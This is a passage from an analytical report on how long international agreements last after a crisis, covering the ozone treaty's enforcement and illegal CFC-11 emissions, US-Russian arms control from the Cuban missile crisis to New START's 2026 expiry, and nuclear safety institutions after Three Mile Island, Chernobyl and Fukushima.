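China and India joined within about two years of the Fund's creation. The trade restrictions were also starting to take effect then, so it is hard to tell how much the Fund and the restrictions each contributed to their decisions.

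The non-compliance procedure begins with the data each country must report every year. If a country exceeds a limit, a committee of ten parties asks for an explanation and a plan with dated targets. The country may receive technical help or money. If it still does not comply, the full meeting of the parties can issue a warning and eventually suspend its trading rights. Russia, for example, announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFCs. Donors helped pay to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000.

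For decades governments relied on help and warnings to enforce the ozone agreement. In November 2025 they suspended a country's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trading HCFCs with other parties until it complies. North Korea had repeatedly exceeded its limits and ignored warnings from three earlier meetings. It already trades little with most countries, so the suspension does not show whether the parties would impose the same penalty on a large economy.

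### DuPont and the cost of substitutes

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were harmful, but it also campaigned against regulation. It largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1981, when new rules seemed unlikely. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

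In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. It still opposed a complete ban, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. The NASA panel reported 11 days later. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in an international agreement. CFCs had become a low-profit product that many companies could make, but few could develop substitutes. An agreement would create demand for the substitutes and would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors, which American rules could not do. Parson questioned a simple version of this story, in which DuPont already had the substitutes when it asked for a treaty. In 1986 the company still expected to need about five years to bring them to market. The new evidence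 and the threat of regulation at home probably mattered as well.

DuPont's interests changed further once it had invested in new factories. A company that sells expensive substitutes loses money if a competitor can still sell CFCs, so it has a reason to support enforcement. Similarly, Honeywell and Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's refrigerant business, had replacements for HFCs to sell and supported the Kigali Amendment.

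Some users found that switching was cheap or even profitable. Northern Telecom, a Canadian electronics company, used a CFC to clean circuit boards until it redesigned the process so that most boards needed no cleaning. It reported spending about $1 million and saving about $4 million.

The American government also had unusually strong reasons to act. In 1988 its environmental agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost, even if no other country acted. Such long-range estimates are very uncertain, but the benefits would exceed the cost even if they were overstated by a factor of ten.

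These low costs make it hard to credit the treaty's design alone for its growing strength. Climate negotiators in the 1990s borrowed several features of the ozone agreements, including a general convention followed by a protocol with binding cuts. But replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive than replacing CFCs, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had no comparable trade restrictions. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Governments may have kept tightening the ozone treaty largely because each step turned out to be affordable.

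### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Countries were supposed to end nearly all production of CFCs by 2010. CFC-11 still leaked from insulating foam in old buildings and appliances, but its concentration in the air was falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. Using air samples from remote sites around the world, they calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. Concentrations had grown higher in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, so the new source was probably in the north. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain such an increase, so the researchers suspected that someone was making CFC-11 again.

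Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that eighteen Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace part of the rise to eastern China. Annual emissions there had grown by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Too few stations were close enough to other regions to locate the rest.

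China's government inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal production equipment and tightened its controls. Montzka and colleagues later found that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008 to 2012 average. Most of the excess had therefore disappeared within about a year and a half of being exposed.

The illegal production of CFC-11 had lasted about six years before anyone exposed it. The formal compliance procedure did not detect it because the procedure relies on data from governments, and the illegal producers did not report to theirs. Scientists found it through a monitoring network that did not depend on government reports. Even then, ending it quickly depended on China's willingness to act against its own companies. Some of the illegally made CFC-11 remains in foam and will leak out over the coming decades.

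A similar problem with another gas has proved harder to solve. HFC-23 is a by-product of making an HCFC, and factories are supposed to capture and destroy it. Since about 2015, measurements have shown much higher emissions than countries report. The gap in 2023 was 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes, according to estimates reported by Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Each tonne warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, so the gap was equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

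The scientific panel attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the unexplained HFC-23 emissions to eastern China. Chinese delegates replied that they were looking for the sources and asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, governments asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily. Better detection has evidently not been enough here. A factory can release HFC-23 to avoid the cost of destroying it while making a product that is still legal.

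### Funding and recovery in 2026

Funding for the treaty has recently declined. For 2024 to 2026 the parties gave the Multilateral Fund a budget of just under $1 billion, the largest ever. For 2027 to 2029 they agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest left over from earlier rounds. allAfrica reported during the talks that the technology panel had estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The agreed budget is 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate.

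EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said the $695 million replenishment did not match developing countries' needs. Donors had a reasonable argument for giving less, because the Fund had not spent all of its previous budget. EIA reports that at the 2025 meeting the United States repeatedly called that budget too high. In July 2026, Australia and the United States argued that it had far exceeded what recipients needed. The smaller budget may therefore reflect slow spending more than declining commitment, although slow spending can mean that projects are behind schedule.

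The secretariat's finances are a clearer warning. Its head told governments in July that, without changes, its cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031. The parties agreed to shorten one meeting in 2027 and hold fewer technical meetings in person. They did not agree on new atmospheric monitoring stations or measures against illegal trade. The existing network for measuring the ozone layer is also shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Cuts to monitoring are especially risky for this treaty because official data alone would not have exposed the CFC-11 emissions.

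Compliance with the main limits nevertheless remains high. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that nearly all parties to the amendment met their first HFC targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, for other products. Governments did not expect this gap to matter because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape. The actual losses are higher. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these losses are slowing the ozone layer's repair. In November 2025 governments could not even agree to request further analysis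 of the problem.

Under the policies in place in 2022, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

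The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this recovery. In 2025 the hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps measure the hole, attributed the greater ozone loss to the weather and said that long-term recovery was still on track.

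The danger to the ozone layer has not passed, though the public pays it much less attention than in the late 1980s. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues estimated that, without controls on these chemicals, two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Governments have kept and tightened the controls for decades with little public pressure, but during that time scientists could show them a problem that the controls were helping to solve. Nobody can yet know whether governments would keep paying for monitoring and enforcement after the ozone layer recovers. They would still need both, because CFCs would be as easy to make as before.

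## How long did arms control last after nuclear scares?

Most governments could give up CFCs at modest cost. Nuclear weapons are harder to bargain over, because the governments that own them believe their survival may depend on them. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements after moments when nuclear war seemed close. Some limited the weapons each side could keep, build or test, and others opened channels of communication or set rules of conduct, such as how warships should behave near each other. By February 2026 every treaty that capped the two countries' nuclear forces had ended, while most of the channels and rules of conduct remained.

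### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

The hotline agreement came most directly from the crisis. One of Khrushchev's letters had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington had sent coded telegrams home through a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. American disarmament proposals had included better communications earlier in 1962, but nobody had acted on them. In June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link. They first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, partly to explain their fleets' movements.

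The test ban has a longer history. In 1954 fallout from an American bomb test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their tests in late 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the talks through declassified American documents. The main obstacle was underground testing, because a small explosion could look like an earthquake on instruments. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets thought the inspectors would spy.

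By the spring of 1960 the two sides were close to a test ban deal. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of agreement at the Paris summit that May. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin. Both crises set back the test ban, though a third later helped bring it about.

In December 1962 Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted eight to ten, although Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The two sides never closed this small gap. In July 1963 Khrushchev instead accepted a narrower treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them without inspectors. Negotiators finished the text in ten days.

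The United States had already suggested a limited test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, before the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963, so the crisis alone did not change his mind. Both leaders had other motives. Testing had reached a record 178 explosions in 1962 amid public anger about fallout, Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on China's nuclear programme, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* argues that the crisis made the treaty "possible, even necessary". "Possible" seems right, but "necessary" is too strong because Khrushchev resisted the treaty for another seven months. The crisis probably hastened an agreement that the two sides had nearly reached before.

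Preparation also helped. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* credits the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961, with work on inspection that became the basis for the treaty. Without that work, negotiators would have had less to offer when relations improved.

The treaty's success made further progress harder. Kimball and Boese (2003) argue in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that moving the explosions underground removed the most visible part of the arms race and, with it, much of the public pressure for a complete ban. Kennedy had also won the support of his military chiefs by promising them a vigorous programme of underground tests. Governments did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not taken effect.

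The evidence that the crisis led to later treaties is weaker. The Option Space, a newsletter that has examined historical warning shots, suggests that the hotline and test ban became "scaffolding" for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first strategic arms agreements of 1972. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. But the UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961, before the crisis, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave negotiators a more recent reason to hurry.

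The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles, because each side feared that the other's defences would force it to build more missiles. The talks began seven years after the crisis. By then the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and satellites could count launchers from above. The crisis may have helped to bring about the agreements, but only through a decade of arms racing, because being outgunned in 1962 gave Soviet leaders a reason to speed up their build-up.

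### After the war scare of 1983

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September with 269 people aboard, and new American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany.

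Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack. The strongest evidence that they did comes from American intelligence. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, cites a 1989 memo in which Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert during the exercise and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In 1990 a presidential advisory board, after more than 75 interviews, concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The board had little doubt that the Soviets were "genuinely worried".

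The historian Simon Miles used archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue the opposite in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). A spy for East Germany at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met four days after the exercise and discussed only domestic business, although it had held an emergency meeting over the airliner. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the stage of simulated nuclear strikes, when commanders who feared a real strike would have been unlikely to relax. Miles traces much of the story to one source, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain.

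Each side's evidence is strongest on a different point. Miles has the better evidence about the leaders in Moscow, but air units can prepare weapons without orders from frightened leaders. Perroots also worried about what would have happened if American forces had answered the alert with one of their own, a danger that existed whether or not anyone in the Politburo expected an attack. American assessments at the time also "differed significantly and evolved over time", according to an editorial note in the State Department's official history that the National Security Archive has published.

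Whether the scare changed the American president matters more for the agreement that followed. A week after the Able Archer exercise, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. His national security adviser, however, later recalled Reagan thinking that the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking their fear, and that the United States should ignore it either way. The diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time. But he does not mention Able Archer in the published passage, and a television film about nuclear war had also just depressed him.

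The agreement usually linked to this scare is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which the two countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The link is much weaker than in 1963. Talks had begun in 1981, when Reagan proposed eliminating this class of missile. Soviet negotiators walked out twelve days after Able Archer ended because the American missiles were arriving, and talks did not resume until March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, accepted inspections that Khrushchev had refused, and in 1987 stopped insisting that the treaty be tied to a deal on missile defence. It is hard to see how the concern Reagan recorded in his diary could have led to a treaty without him.

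The 1983 scare also fails Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the public learned about it only years later. People marched against nuclear weapons that autumn because of the missile deployments, which were public. A near miss that governments keep secret may frighten a few officials, but it cannot lead voters to pressure their governments.

### Which agreements survived

The table covers the agreements that followed the two scares, together with New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

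| Agreement | Signed | In force | End or present status | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | June 1963 | No end announced | – |
| Limited test ban | August 1963 | October 1963 | In force | – |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | In force, permanent since 1995 | – |
| Incidents at sea | May 1972 | May 1972 | No end announced | – |
| SALT I interim agreement | May 1972 | October 1972 | Expired October 1977 | Five-year term |
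| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | October 1972 | Ended June 2002 | US withdrew to build missile defences |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres | September 1987 | September 1987 | No end announced | – |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | Ended August 2019 | US withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | Expired February 2026 | Fixed term, no successor |

The four agreements that capped or eliminated missiles, or defences against them, lasted about 5, 15, 30 and 31 years. Three of them lasted longer than the nine-year effect of a flood on insurance purchases. Four agreements are too few for a reliable average, and two of them ended on dates the negotiators had written into the text.

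The incidents-at-sea agreement set rules of conduct for the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft had followed each other closely, and several had collided or crashed. The navies agreed not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions and to meet every year to discuss complaints. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice.

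Agreements and hotlines can survive without being respected or regularly used. In April 2016 Russian jets flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic, although the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was in force. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the presidents existed but was not in use. Hotlines are meant for emergencies, so disuse does not prove failure, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether an unused line has been neglected.

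### What has replaced New START?

Nothing binding has replaced New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and up to 18 inspections a year. Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026) explains that the treaty ran for ten years and could be extended by no more than five years in total. The two presidents used all five in 2021, so they needed a new agreement to keep binding limits after 5 February 2026.

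Much of the treaty had stopped working before then. Inspections paused in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, shortly after the United States formally accused it of violating the treaty, and the regular exchange of data ended. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. According to a State Department report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia was probably near the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly. Inspections therefore lasted nine years, data exchange about twelve, and the legal limits fifteen.

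In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month arrangement. Asked whether there was a temporary deal, the White House press secretary said "Not to my knowledge", according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

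Such restraint can last. After SALT I expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union said they would keep to its limits, and they broadly did until Reagan abandoned the policy in 1986. But they were negotiating for much of that time. In August 2026, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Washington and Moscow had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

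On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal two-party or three-party talks, although he thought the leaders' meetings might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

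The declaration also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Gorbachev first issued jointly in 1985. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the leaders of the five permanent Security Council members repeated it in January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at using nuclear weapons. The statement has lasted 41 years, but repeating it does not require a government to remove any missiles.

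### Why limits ended and channels mostly survived

An arms limit makes each side give up weapons it would otherwise have. Whether the agreement remains worthwhile depends on whether the other side complies, which weapons it covers and what countries outside it are building. A hotline does not reduce anyone's arsenal, and neither side can gain much by cheating on it. It is also most useful when relations are bad, which is when limits are hardest to maintain.

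Disputes over cheating did the most damage to the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. Inspectors could not settle the argument because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, after both sides had destroyed the missiles it covered. The limited test ban avoided this problem because other countries could detect a forbidden test from far away.

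New technology undermined the ABM Treaty. In 1972 neither side could stop thousands of incoming missiles. By 2001 President George W. Bush wanted to stop a handful from a country such as North Korea, and he announced the American withdrawal three months after the September 11 attacks. New START left out some weapons that later became important, including Russia's new nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile. It also never covered tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and which Russia has in much larger numbers than the United States.

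China belonged to none of the treaties limiting American and Russian missiles. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the INF Treaty if China were a member. China now has more than 600 nuclear warheads, but it refuses to join talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia wants Britain and France to be part of any future deal, according to RANE's *Implications of the Last Major U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Agreement's Expiration* (2026). A limit on five countries is much harder to negotiate than a limit on two, whereas a hotline between Washington and Moscow works just as well without China.

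A change of government can save arms limits as well as end them. New START nearly expired in February 2021, after the first Trump administration had tried to bring China into a wider deal. Joe Biden took office on 20 January and agreed an extension with two days to spare. Under American law, though, ending a treaty is easier than replacing it, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, while a new treaty needs approval by two thirds of the Senate.

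Unlike the chemical security programme, none of these limits lapsed through inattention. Bush ended the ABM treaty and Trump ended the INF treaty because the treaties stopped the United States from building weapons they wanted. Neither treaty had an end date, so neither could expire because of a missed vote. But both allowed a party to leave with six months' notice, so a determined president could still end them, and neither had trade penalties like the ozone treaty's.

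The channels cost very little by comparison. The hotline needs equipment, translators and regular test messages, and the incidents-at-sea agreement needs an annual meeting. Few officials can earn credit by abolishing them. Commanders on both sides also benefit, since captains who follow the rules at sea are less likely to lose their ships. This is consistent with technical organisations being shut down less often than security ones.

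The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are exceptions, as limits that have lasted. The test ban allowed underground testing, so it did little to constrain the established nuclear powers. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up, and each gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build them. France and China never signed the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

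Some channels have failed too. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and did not restore them for more than a year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, lists the loss of New START's commission for resolving disputes among the harms of the treaty's expiry. Warnings that depended on New START also stopped, but Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to give notice of missile launches under a separate agreement from 1988.

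### Was it rational to let the limits end?

American officials argue that New START had become outdated. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. The United States may have to deter Russia and China at the same time, and the treaty prevented it from deploying more strategic warheads in response to China's build-up. DiNanno also called Russia's advantage in tactical weapons "intolerable", and Trump said that Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty.

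The end of the ABM Treaty gives some support to the view that an old limit can end without the rest of arms control collapsing. Bush and Putin signed a new treaty cutting deployed warheads in May 2002, before the US withdrawal had taken effect, and both arsenals kept shrinking for years, although critics had warned that the withdrawal would start an arms race.

The long-term record is less reassuring. In 2018, Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. He had reasons to blame Washington, and Russia might have built the weapons anyway. But they include some of the "novel" systems that DiNanno now wants a treaty to cover.

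Defenders of New START reply that limits are useful even between rivals who distrust each other. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues that good agreements make each side more predictable to the other and help both avoid expensive build-ups. Without inspections and data, each military has to plan for the worst the other might be doing. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, told the Senate that if both countries abandoned the limits, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

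The case for replacing New START is stronger than the case for letting it end without a replacement. The treaty did not cover China or tactical weapons, but its expiry has not filled those gaps, and China was no more willing to negotiate afterwards. Putin's offer to keep the warhead limit for a year did not include verification, so the United States could not have been sure that Russia was complying, but it cannot monitor Russia's warheads any better without the limit. Accepting the offer would have been a real disadvantage only if the United States had wanted to deploy more than 1,550 warheads during that year.

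## What became of industry rules made after nuclear accidents and the 2008 financial crash?

Unlike arms control treaties, which bind governments, the rules that follow an industrial accident or a financial crash mostly bind companies, which have to pay for the changes and can keep lobbying against them after the public has lost interest. American electric utilities have nevertheless kept up an inspection scheme they founded in 1979, after a reactor accident. Banks have succeeded in getting many of the rules made after the 2008 crash loosened, but they still hold much more capital than they did before it.

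### Three Mile Island and the operators' own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but some 140,000 people left the area. Operators at a plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake 18 months earlier, when a similar valve stuck open, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew in Pennsylvania.

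President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry also had to set and police its own standards, in a passage quoted in Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*. By December 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and were paying for it themselves.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches control-room crews and maintenance work, interviews employees and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. Between visits, INPO tracks data such as equipment performance and the number of unplanned events. When it finds a serious enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", as the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains.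 INPO also gives each plant an overall grade, which it shares with the industry's chief executives but not the public, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face the heads of other companies, who have reason to be annoyed.

Insurance adds to the pressure because, under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability cover. An owner can now owe more than $150 million per reactor. In 1979 the limit was $5 million, which would not have ruined a utility, and the utilities probably worried more that another accident would turn the public against every plant. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, nonetheless argues that this "suicide pact", as he calls it, drove them to found INPO.

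They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer whose members share the costs of plant damage and long shutdowns. Devanney considers it nearly impossible for a plant to get insurance without belonging to INPO, and insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, and it has sometimes needed the government's help. In the 1980s it repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and its top executives soon left. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the sociologist Joseph Rees, concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's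 backing.

Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), 47 years after the Three Mile Island accident. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as saying that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

The effect of the reviews is harder to separate from that of other changes. American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by 2002, and research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants to competitive companies and combining them under fewer owners had also raised output by about 10 per cent. INPO has also missed serious problems.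 In 2002 workers at the Ohio plant discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water.

New companies may put more strain on the arrangement than the old ones did. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Most of the others have never run a reactor, and some said they might join later. The NRC also plans to reduce inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture is strong. If Rees was right, weaker regulation would also weaken the self-policing that is supposed to make up for it.

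### Chernobyl and the two quick treaties

Three Mile Island led to no treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and the United States could fix most of the failings the accident exposed by itself. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation.

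Exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a government to notify other countries of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries can request and give help. The notification convention took effect in October 1986 and the assistance convention in February 1987. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had text to work from. The duties were also light, since sending a warning causes a government some embarrassment but doesn't require it to rebuild a reactor.

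In May 1989, operators meeting in Moscow also founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled on INPO, to exchange information and review one another's plants. According to INPO's *Our History*, the founders set aside competitive and regional differences because they saw safety as a common interest. WANO now includes nearly every company that runs a commercial reactor. It is weaker than INPO, however, because most countries lack the American combination of shared insurance and a regulator willing to back up a bad review.

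A binding treaty on the safety of the plants themselves took longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, after the Soviet Union's collapse had drawn attention to the condition of its reactors in eastern Europe. Members must have an independent regulator, review the safety of their plants and report to each other every three years, but the convention has no penalties. The European Union had more leverage over some of the same governments. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close old Soviet-designed reactors to join it, and had closed them all by the end of 2009. Russia, which had no such incentive, still runs modified reactors of the Chernobyl type.

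### Why Fukushima produced only a plan

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. That June the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, proposed that the agency check one in ten of the world's reactors over three years. In September governments approved an action plan that only encouraged countries to invite such reviews.

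Switzerland tried again in 2013, proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required owners to upgrade existing plants toward the standard expected of new ones. The United States and Russia opposed it. In February 2015 the members settled for a declaration with similar aims but no legal force.

Cost probably explains much of the difference from 1986. Rules for existing reactors could require expensive work at hundreds of plants, and the countries with the most reactors faced the largest bills. The need for a new treaty was also less obvious, because conventions on notification, assistance and safety already existed and most of the radioactive material had blown out over the Pacific. Governments could treat the Fukushima disaster as a failure by Japan's regulator and the plant's owner.

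Institutions that already had the power to make binding rules did make them. The European Union wrote a stricter safety objective into law in 2014. The NRC ordered American plants to buy backup pumps and generators, but in 2019 it voted 3 to 2 to drop a planned requirement that plants protect this equipment against the more severe floods and earthquakes considered possible under newer estimates. WANO had paid little attention in its earlier reviews to whether a plant's design could withstand a tsunami. It extended the reviews to cover design and emergency planning, and shortened the usual interval between them from six years to four.

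### Have governments given notice?

The notification convention has held up well in membership, with about 130 countries, though its use is a better test. Japan told the IAEA about Fukushima on the day of the tsunami, but South Korea complained that nobody had warned it before the plant's owner released 11,500 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea three weeks later.

A clearer failure came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur in nature. No government reported a release. In 2019, Olivier Masson and colleagues used the measurements to trace it to the southern Urals, most likely to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. The amounts that reached other countries were not dangerous, which may have given Russia a legal excuse. The duty to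 report applies only to releases that could matter for another country's safety, and the government where the accident happens is the first to judge whether they could.

In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists, and Russia at first gave a misleading account. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did not clearly require Russia to do more, because it makes reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

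Governments have left the rule in place but have sometimes stayed silent when it suited them. Independent measurements exposed what official reports had left out, as they did with the illegal CFC-11. A government tempted to hide a large accident today would know that foreign instruments would probably detect it within days.

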